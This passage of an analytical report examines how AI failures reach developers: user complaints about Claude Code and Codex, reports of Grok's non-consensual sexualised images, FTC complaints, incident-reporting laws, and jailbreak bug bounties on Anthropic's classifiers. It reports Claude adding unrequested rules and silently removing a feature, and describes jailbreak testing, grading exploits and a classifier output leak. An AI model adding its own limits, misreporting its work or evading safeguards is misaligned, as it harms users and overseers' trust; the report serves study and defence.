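By then many customers were angry. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The AMD complaint first appeared on GitHub, according to the software vendor Gaugr. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that seven weeks without an explanation had encouraged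 speculation, and that programmers need information during an incident more than a detailed account afterwards. Its claim that Anthropic degraded the product "silently" is unfair in the case of the March change, which the company had announced in the product.

Anthropic then opened an account on X to explain its product decisions, and promised that more of its staff would use the same version as customers. OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public setup during its Codex investigation. Staff use of the public version may help more than reading more posts, because employees who encounter a fault themselves can report it in full detail.

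### Which failures go viral

People share AI failures that surprise, amuse or appal them, so obvious failures may get developers' attention sooner than subtle ones. Of the three Anthropic bugs of 2025, the easiest to recognise put stray Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic fixed it first, after eight days. The misrouting bug, which only made some answers worse, had begun 20 days before the stray characters appeared and lasted 30 days. The lost-token bug affected several models, and Anthropic eventually undid the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, without ever reproducing the fault there. This order fits the idea that obvious failures get attention sooner, but three bugs are too few to prove it, and they also differed in how many requests they affected.

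Private harms are even less likely to reach developers this way. A person who received dangerous medical advice would have to make their medical question public to complain about it. Someone whose photo a stranger has digitally undressed, as happened with Grok, can't post the evidence without spreading the image. The Claude users who came to believe something false didn't know they had anything to post.

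Even when a failure goes viral, public discussion may focus on something else. During the November 2026 dispute, Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, complained that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore customers' stated preferences about skin colour and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Much of the response was about whether anyone should build such an app. Judging by Pearl's account of the logs Kozloski published, though, the technical failure seems worth investigating. The agent apparently agreed to add a feature, then removed it without reporting the removal.

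Screenshots are also weak evidence. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it, and a genuine screenshot may leave out earlier messages in which the user told the chatbot what to say. Genuine screenshots can also be out of date. Some that circulated in November came from Fable 5's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and limits. The card dated from June, when Anthropic was still secretly limiting the model's help with AI research.

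Users also tend to post replies in which the model admits fault. Schirano mentioned that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when challenged. Drew Breunig, a software founder whose blog post 凤凰网 cites, objected that questioning a model proves nothing, because after a long and disappointing session it will nearly always apologise, even for a correct decision. So although a screenshot of an AI system admitting to sabotage persuades other users, it is almost no help to the engineer who has to find the cause.

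### When users say a model has got worse

Users constantly complain on developers' forums that a model has deteriorated. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some people report worse work, others say the program hangs, and one asks whether there is an outage. *Codex consistency issues since 5.6* makes a similar complaint about a later version and adds that older models suddenly get much worse whenever a new one comes out. There are too many such threads for a developer to investigate them all, but complaints like these were among the first signs of Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026.

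OpenAI's Codex investigation is the most informative test of whether public complaints are right. Complaints had grown around the launch of a new model in mid-September 2025, although neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics showed a problem. A group of engineers spent a working week solely on proposing and checking possible causes. They compared versions of the software, examined changes to the model's instructions, and trained a statistical model to see whether users on particular hardware or versions were more likely to stop using Codex.

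OpenAI found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI took it out of service. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained of slowness. Response times had improved overall, but in a few reported sessions the model wasted time by retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

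Part of the decline probably came from changes in how people were using Codex. When a conversation gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and tests confirmed that the work gets worse each time this happens. A growing share of sessions were reaching that length, and users were also connecting more outside tools. Someone who moved from short tasks to long, complicated ones would see worse results from the same model and might sincerely report that it had changed.

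Anthropic's two postmortems supported users' complaints more clearly. The Claude Code complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026), though the models weren't at fault. In a smaller case, people said their Codex allowance was running out too fast, and OpenAI traced some of the reports to a fraud filter that was wrongly limiting certain accounts.

Users have been better at spotting symptoms than at explaining them. In 2025 Anthropic felt it had to deny that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand. In November 2026 it said that some of the supposed sabotage was "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Arbus said the same behaviour occurs in models that never had the new limits on AI research. If so, the accusation of sabotage was wrong, but users had noticed a real failure, which Anthropic says it is working to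 reduce.

The published cases don't show how often user complaints uncover a fault. Companies have more reason to publish an investigation that finds a bug than one that finds nothing, so these cases probably make users look more reliable than they are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published both the number of complaints that a model "got worse" and the number that helped find a fault.

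## What happens to reports of abuse and harm?

A woman whose photo a stranger has altered with AI has no conversation to send the developer, unlike a user who posts a chatbot's bad answer. She may not have an account with the AI company or know which tool made the picture, and she doesn't know exactly what the stranger typed. She needs the picture removed and the developer to change the tool so that it stops making more, but companies designed most abuse channels for removal.

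### Where a harmed person can turn

The most direct way to report abuse or harm is the "report" option inside a product. In a chatbot, it works much like a thumbs-down, but with categories such as sexual content or self-harm. On a social network, it sends a post to moderators, who decide whether the post breaks the site's rules.

Google Play also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and tells developers to use those reports to improve their filters. The rule helps the app's users, but it may not help people shown in altered photos, who may never have installed the app.

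People without an account can fill in a web form or write to a safety mailbox. The staff who read these reports can often delete a post or ban an account, but they must pass the report on to someone else to have a model retrained or a filter changed. Some bug bounties now pay for reports of abuse risks, though they suit researchers better than victims.

People can report child abuse images to hotlines such as the CyberTipline in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Analysts assess the image and can alert the police or the company hosting it. American law also requires online services to report such material to the CyberTipline when they learn of it. The hotlines focus on the image and the offender, so the company whose AI made the image may not be told unless it also hosts it.

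Since May 2026, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A British law requires services where users share content to make illegal content easy to report and to act on complaints, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a page by the communications regulator Ofcom. That law doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to its user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography, as Katten explains in *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms*.

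Regulators have started to examine the reporting tools themselves. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had given Facebook and Instagram users inadequate tools for reporting scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests making it easy for users to report large numbers of suspected scams.

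### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, X let its users edit photos with Grok. Users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

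Those New York Times reporters used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

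The group based its estimate of more than 23,000 images of children on 101 it found in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither count measured consent. The campaign group counted people in swimwear or underwear, so some of the images probably showed adults who had asked for them. The OECD incident entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, calls all three million images non-consensual, but the evidence does not establish that.

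Months earlier, in August 2025, a group of civil society organisations had warned xAI that it was close to releasing a "torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026).

### Who complained, and how

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on New Year's Eve and soon found nearly naked versions of herself circulating. When she protested on X, a crowd of copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. Complaining publicly to get a developer's attention can therefore make the harm worse for the person complaining.

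Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, told the Associated Press that she began reporting deepfakes through X's reporting system in 2025. She said X first replied that the images broke no rules, and later promised not to allow images of her to be used or altered without her consent. She sued xAI on 15 January 2026. Her court filing alleges that some images stayed up for as long as seven days after she reported them and that Grok made more, according to Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*. Another woman, suing anonymously, alleges that Grok's picture of her was visible for three days while she missed work trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Asked about St. Clair's claims, xAI answered only "Legacy Media Lies".

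If her account is right, X reviewed each report as a complaint about a single picture. A moderator can decide that a bikini picture is within the rules without asking why Grok generated it.

Others went to the authorities. Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving reports since late 2025, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). Malaysia's regulator cited public complaints, and Britain's data protection office contacted X and xAI after receiving complaints, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In the Netherlands, reports surged at Offlimits, a centre for people affected by online sexual abuse.

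Evidence also disappeared quickly. In one ten-minute period on 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the requests were gone from X within 90 minutes, so a woman who found a picture the next morning might not have been able to show what request had produced it.

### What made xAI act

The table pairs the main complaints with the company's responses. The dates for xAI's filters come from its lawyers' letters, which appear in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

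| 2026 | Pressure on the company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 January | Women complain on X; Reuters reports the images; French ministers go to prosecutors; India sends X a formal notice | The Grok account posts that it has found "lapses in safeguards"; around 4 January xAI adds filters against sexualised images of children |
| 5–9 January | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January; the European Commission calls the images illegal and orders X to keep its records | X limits image creation by the Grok account to paying users |
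| 10–14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom and California's attorney general open investigations | X says the Grok account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| 15–20 January | Reporters show that the new limits have gaps | xAI applies stricter limits worldwide |

Press coverage and regulators seem to have influenced the company more than individual reports did. Australians had complained to their regulator, and St. Clair to X, before the end of the year. The earliest dated change came around 4 January, two days after Reuters published. The main restriction came on 14 January, the day California's attorney general opened an investigation. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that X made the changes shortly after the investigation opened.

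Reuters relied on complaints that women had posted on X. These complaints reached xAI through journalists and governments, while the women's direct reports of pictures led to no visible change in Grok.

The order of events can't prove what caused each decision, since xAI may already have been working on filters. Neither xAI nor X has published how many reports it received, and Ofcom refused a freedom of information request about X's response to the regulator's questions. The early admission of "lapses" may not have been a statement by anyone at the company, because it came from the Grok account, which posts text that the chatbot writes. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the admission alongside a "deluge of complaints".

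Staffing may help explain the slow start. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). If one in a thousand of the sexualised images of women had led to a report, there would have been about 200 reports a day. X's moderators would have seen them first, but a safety team of three could hardly have followed up many of them.

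### Checking whether Grok had stopped

The first restrictions were narrow. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January the Grok account mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. The Guardian turned photos of clothed women into videos of them stripping and was able to post them on X.

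Offlimits wrote to xAI and X on 4 February, demanding that they stop the undressing of real people without consent and the production of child abuse images. It got no answer at first, and then sued because it had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, ten days after Offlimits had served the summonses, and categorically denied that Grok could still make such images.

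At a meeting three days later, Offlimits said its own tests showed otherwise. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. An engineer would need most of those details to reproduce the failure, and Offlimits could supply them only because it had run the tests. A victim who had only found a picture online wouldn't have had them.

That same day, Offlimits got Grok to make a sexualised video from a photo of a real man, and it sent the companies examples on 11 March. The court found that this cast reasonable doubt on the denial. It also noted that the companies argued both that Grok could no longer produce child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

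The companies also admitted in court that they hadn't tested prompts giving a child's age, because doing so would be illegal, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). A developer that can't legally run such tests depends more than usual on outsiders who come across the failure, and those outsiders also face legal risks if they try to confirm it.

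On 26 March the court ordered xAI to stop generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, and to stop producing child abuse material there. It rejected the argument that only the users who typed the requests were responsible. Each of the three companies faced a penalty of €100,000 a day for breaking the order, up to €10 million. They also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied, which is much more than most people who file a report can expect.

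In June, after the order, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

The public investigations have been slower than the lawsuit. According to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, leaving X as the company under investigation. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content to finish sooner, but the case remained open, with no findings against X. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the result during the week in December when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

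Ofcom has had more success with reports of suspected terrorist and hate content. In May 2026 X made commitments on how it handles these reports from British users, and its first quarterly figures showed faster reviews. Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removes illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Similar figures for reports about Grok's images would show whether that reporting channel works better than it did in January.

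### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

Some people who can't get an answer from a developer write to a consumer regulator. Gizmodo's *This was trauma by simulation* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, based on a freedom of information request. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription or had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites. Others had followed bad advice that made one person's puppy sick and burned another person's skin. A separate request by the news site FedScoop produced about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to its article *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* (September 2025).

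The 93 complaints amount to fewer than one for every five million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. Most people with a problem probably never think of complaining to the FTC, so the total is almost useless for estimating how common any failure is.

A few of the complaints described serious harm. In March 2025 a mother reported that her son had suffered a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and not to listen to his parents. Hers was one of seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. She could see what was happening when her son could not, but the feedback buttons were in his account. Some people said they wrote to the FTC because they couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI.

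Other complaints were specific enough to go straight to an engineer. In one from FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a person objected that ChatGPT users couldn't revoke all their shared conversation links at once and had to delete them one by one, which left private material exposed in the meantime. The complainant also explained who might be hurt and cited the law that OpenAI may have broken. This is a better bug report than most thumbs-down comments, but it went to an agency that couldn't change the product.

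The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints. It keeps them in a database that law enforcement agencies use to choose and build cases. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. It isn't known whether the complaints influenced that decision, whether OpenAI ever saw the mother's report, or whether anything came of it.

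### When developers must report incidents

Consumer complaints are voluntary, and the agencies that receive them don't have to tell the developer. Newer laws require developers to report some incidents to the government, and California also lets the public report them. These laws apply to the largest developers or to particular uses of AI, and they define incidents narrowly.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
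|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most heavily trained models; members of the public may also report | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers | Serious safety incidents involving their most advanced models | 72 hours |
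| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that have signed its safety chapter | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, once the rules for high-risk systems apply | Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring | Serious incidents caused by the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases |

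Most of what users find would fall outside the American rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Grok's images harmed a very large number of people through embarrassment, fear and abuse, which the definition doesn't cover. Seven complaints of delusions wouldn't qualify either. A member of the public can send California a report, but the law doesn't guarantee a reply.

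The EU code is broader. A breach of data protection law could count as a breach of fundamental rights, and the Amsterdam court's provisional view was that a Grok undressing video broke data protection law. xAI has signed the code's safety chapter. If the code covered the images and xAI knew about them by 2 January, its first report would have been due around 17 January. It isn't publicly known whether xAI sent one.

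The code also comes closest to connecting victims with developers. Signatories are supposed to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media. They are also supposed to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents to the company or, where a channel exists, to the authorities. It is hard to judge from outside how well any company does this, because the code doesn't require regulators to publish the reports they receive.

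Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it. The summary will be anonymised and will combine the cases, and the law exempts the individual reports from public records requests. Someone who reported an incident may therefore be unable to tell whether it was counted.

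## What have jailbreak bug bounties found?

People who take part in a jailbreak bounty usually learn how the company judged their report, because it decides beforehand which questions the model must refuse, what counts as an answer and how much it will pay. The company also receives the exact prompts, which the victims of Grok's images could almost never supply. But a bounty covers only failures the company thought to ask about, and most programmes admit only a few hundred people.

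### How a jailbreak bounty works

AI companies also run ordinary security bounties, which pay for flaws in software, such as a way into someone else's account. Anthropic runs one on HackerOne. OpenAI's paid rewards for 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Since November, OpenAI has offered up to $172,000 for an exceptional find, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The jailbreak programmes pay considerably less.

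A jailbroken model may give a vague, partial or wrong answer, so the organisers need a pass mark. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Anthropic used in its first test of safety classifiers. Staff chose ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, put each one to a model without safety training, and had a language model list the key points in its answers. A language model then checked the answers participants submitted against these lists. An answer passed if it covered at least half as many key points as the model without safety training did on average. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced passing answers to all ten questions.

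Participants also had to submit their message IDs so that Anthropic could retrieve the exchanges and confirm that the model had written the answers. This filters out misattributed answers, a common problem in jailbreak reports. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, according to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek.

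Most programmes admit only people the company has invited. For its first test, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It had an older model, Claude 3 Opus, score the applicants' written answers for skill, effort and ethics. Companies often test safeguards before release, when a jailbreak can't yet hurt anyone. Some make participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which some jailbreakers object to.

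### Anthropic's first test

Anthropic announced the test in August 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company was already paying invited researchers to find safety problems in its released models, and now wanted them to attack classifiers it hadn't yet deployed.

The test lasted two months and had 183 active participants, defined as those who sent at least 15 prompts and ran into the classifiers at least three times. More than half of those invited did less than that. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, gives the total effort as more than 3,000 hours. This is the conservative end of Sharma and colleagues' estimate of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They based the estimate on usage logs and a survey of participants, who may have exaggerated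 their hours.

Participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers set aside 28, mostly because they were invalid or attacked the wrong subject. None of the other 85 contained passing answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter rule that required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions. The best participant managed six by combining several reports.

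The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question, but only four passed on the hardest. With ten easier questions, someone might well have found a "universal" jailbreak of the same classifiers.

Passing answers weren't necessarily dangerous, either. When the researchers read the highest-scoring reports, they found that participants had mostly exploited the grading. Their answers were long and mentioned many of the expected points, but would have helped someone build a weapon much less than the unrestricted model's answers. Grading by counting points can make safeguards look weaker than they are.

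One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that its software had kept sending up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier flagged an answer. The company treated this as a fault in the software around the classifier, so it could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That distinction wouldn't matter to someone trying to build a weapon, but the report was probably one of the most useful in the programme for a developer, because retraining the classifier would not have fixed the fault.

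Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because rewards rose with the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of this was for the surveys. The total comes to about $20 for each estimated hour of work.

The classifiers in this test were also far too strict for real use, since they would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but participants in the first bounty never attacked it.

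### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told participants whether they had passed. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

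For the first five days, nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge. Four participants did in the last two days. One of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal, partly because the participant had to give the model parts of one answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

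The usual figures for the challenge are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, but these count only people who passed at least one level. Altogether, 13,960 users tried it in more than 800,000 chats and spent, by Anthropic's estimate, over 10,000 hours on it. Nearly all of them earned nothing, and the prizes average about $15 an hour for the smaller group and at most $5.50 an hour for all users.

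The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. In most cases, participants ran the grader again. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. It also regraded the work of two people who had reached the last level, either by hand or at least outside the live system.

Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal has no grader and could test a recipe only by trying to follow it. In normal use, the company could also have watched for people who kept triggering the classifiers and updated its defences, which it deliberately left unchanged for the whole week of the challenge. Both points are fair, but the second depends on how quickly the company would notice and respond, which the challenge couldn't measure.

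### Tests of four later systems

In May 2025 Anthropic began another invitation-only programme with HackerOne, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers, and raised the top reward to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). The programme ended that month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and participants moved to a new programme for that model.

Neither announcement came with results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported figures for four classifier systems. The first system protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figures for it probably come from the May programme. Participants faced eight questions, again about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer again passed if it had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it passed on more than five questions.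 The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

| System tested | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
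| Final system, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first system. The one universal jailbreak of the second system took 100 hours. For the final system, the researchers estimated 1,736 hours of work in total.

Later systems did better, but the numbers of jailbreaks are small. Participants found 13 serious jailbreaks of the first system in 695,000 attempts, and one of the final system in 198,000. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none, so the result is reasonable evidence that the final system is stronger than the first. It is hardly any evidence that the final system is stronger than the third, because at the third system's rate the chance of one or none would be 48%.

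The finding of no universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence of improvement. If the final system had been as vulnerable to them as the first, there would still have been about a one in three chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts. These calculations assume that each attempt is independent. In practice a few skilled people find most of the jailbreaks, so the results also depend on who happens to take part, which adds further uncertainty.

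Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the third system, for which the table shows none. This took substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers don't name these experts, but they thank the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking various versions. The bounty produced 569,000 attempts on the third system without finding a universal jailbreak, but a determined attacker could still find one.

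Access to the model was free, so some participants may have been using it for other work instead of trying to break it. The researchers therefore left out anyone whose prompts the classifiers blocked less than 5% of the time. They later replaced the free credits with a version of the model that could be used only for the test. They also gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, which improved the reports. Finally, they raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut it for narrower ones.

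### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic ran another bounty before it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Quartz (2026), citing Anthropic, reported that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, before launch without finding one. At the end of June, three weeks after the release, Anthropic said it still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

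But older jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 from its first day. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models, according to their severity and impact. It catalogues them and tries every one on each new model. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

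These 11 successes don't contradict Anthropic, because a catalogued jailbreak may unblock only one kind of request and Hall doesn't claim that any of the 11 was universal. The fall from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic's defences improved a great deal against known techniques, although 0DIN had to stop testing when Anthropic suspended access to the model. The count also comes from a company that sells a tool for testing models against the same catalogue, and it doesn't show how much harm each jailbreak allowed. Still, 0DIN's method complements a bounty, which pays people to invent new jailbreaks, because it costs little to repeat and catches old ones that still work on a new model.

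The HackerOne programme for Fable 5, which opened around the beginning of July, covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Unlike the tests of unreleased classifiers, it covers safeguards already in public use, so other people may already know about a jailbreak when it is reported. The programme has no fixed list of questions, and Anthropic rates each jailbreak on a draft severity scale. Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block, such as writing ransomware, and what they should allow, such as fixing known flaws. The classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so someone who got Fable 5 to write a scam letter probably couldn't report it through the programme. Getting the model to reveal its standing instructions doesn't count either, because Anthropic publishes them.

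Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results from this programme, so outsiders can't tell how many useful reports it has received.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. It covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions at scale, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around account bans and similar controls. It pays nothing for a trick that makes ChatGPT swear or give out information that anyone could find with a search engine.

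OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate fix. Model failures such as giving dangerous advice to frightened people seldom have such a fix, unlike many flaws in ordinary software. Some of the failures that matter most to users are therefore the least likely to qualify.

Jailbreak reports go to private programmes. OpenAI has run several on biological weapons, covering ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the last of these into a permanent Bio Bounty for its newest models, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants must beat a challenge that OpenAI sets in advance. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a confidentiality agreement if accepted. OpenAI may also pay for partial successes, at its discretion.

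Unlike Anthropic's short campaigns, a permanent programme lets people report a jailbreak when they find it, without waiting for the next campaign. But OpenAI has announced the rewards without giving results, such as the number of participants or successful reports. The higher reward may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, that the company is more worried about them, or that too few skilled people applied at $25,000. Even at $50,000, a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards against biological weapons earns less than a third of the maximum reward for an ordinary security flaw.

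### What "no universal jailbreak" is worth

Bounties test a system better than a company's own staff could alone. Participants in Anthropic's first test knew how the defences were built, could resubmit after learning which answers had passed, and had a financial reason to succeed. The same kind of test found universal jailbreaks of the February 2025 system and of two later ones, so bounties don't always end without finding one. The time participants needed rose from 27 hours to 100, which probably makes jailbreaking harder for casual criminals, although the 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak.

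However, hours spent without finding a universal jailbreak only put an upper limit on how easy it is to find one. Assuming participants find them at a steady average rate, a group that finds none in 1,000 hours could still have a rate as high as one per 330 hours, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none. Ten people working full time would put in 400 hours in a week. For the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's final system, the corresponding limit is one per 580 hours.

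An hour from an expert with automated tools is worth more than an hour from a beginner, so skill matters more than total hours. For example, experts broke the third system, and the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in other protected systems too. At an average of $15 or $20 an hour, with most people earning nothing, a bounty may not attract many such experts. Sharma and colleagues also point out that participants were paid once an answer reached half the unrestricted model's detail, so they had no financial incentive to look for a jailbreak that gave more.

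The claim also covers only universal jailbreaks. Nine reports in the first test passed on more than six of ten questions, but a person who needs help with only two or three steps would need much less. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, it argues, making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who gets reliable help with only some of them will fail. That reasoning is convincing for an amateur with nobody else to ask, but less convincing for a trained chemist who is stuck on one problem.

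Finally, nearly all the published numbers concern weapons of mass destruction, an area where Anthropic has put unusual effort into its defences. They provide no evidence about how easily someone could get the same model to help a stalker or encourage a teenager who wants to stop eating.

### Who and what the rules keep out

Invitations reduce noise, and Anthropic also said that a small group lets staff reply to submissions promptly. The public challenge required no invitation, and fewer than one in 40 of its 13,960 users passed even the first level. Reading a report from each of the others would take up most of a team's time. Anthropic avoided this by having software grade the answers, which is possible only when everyone is attacking the same few questions.

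But an application form can also reject a skilled jailbreaker. Anthropic asked Claude 3 Opus to score applications for qualities that a good writer with a conventional career can easily show, but that a talented teenager who jailbreaks models for fun may not. Nobody can check how often this happens, because the company never sees what the rejected applicants would have found. Outsiders in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week, after invited participants had failed for two months, but the two results aren't comparable because the invited participants were attacking classifiers that refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

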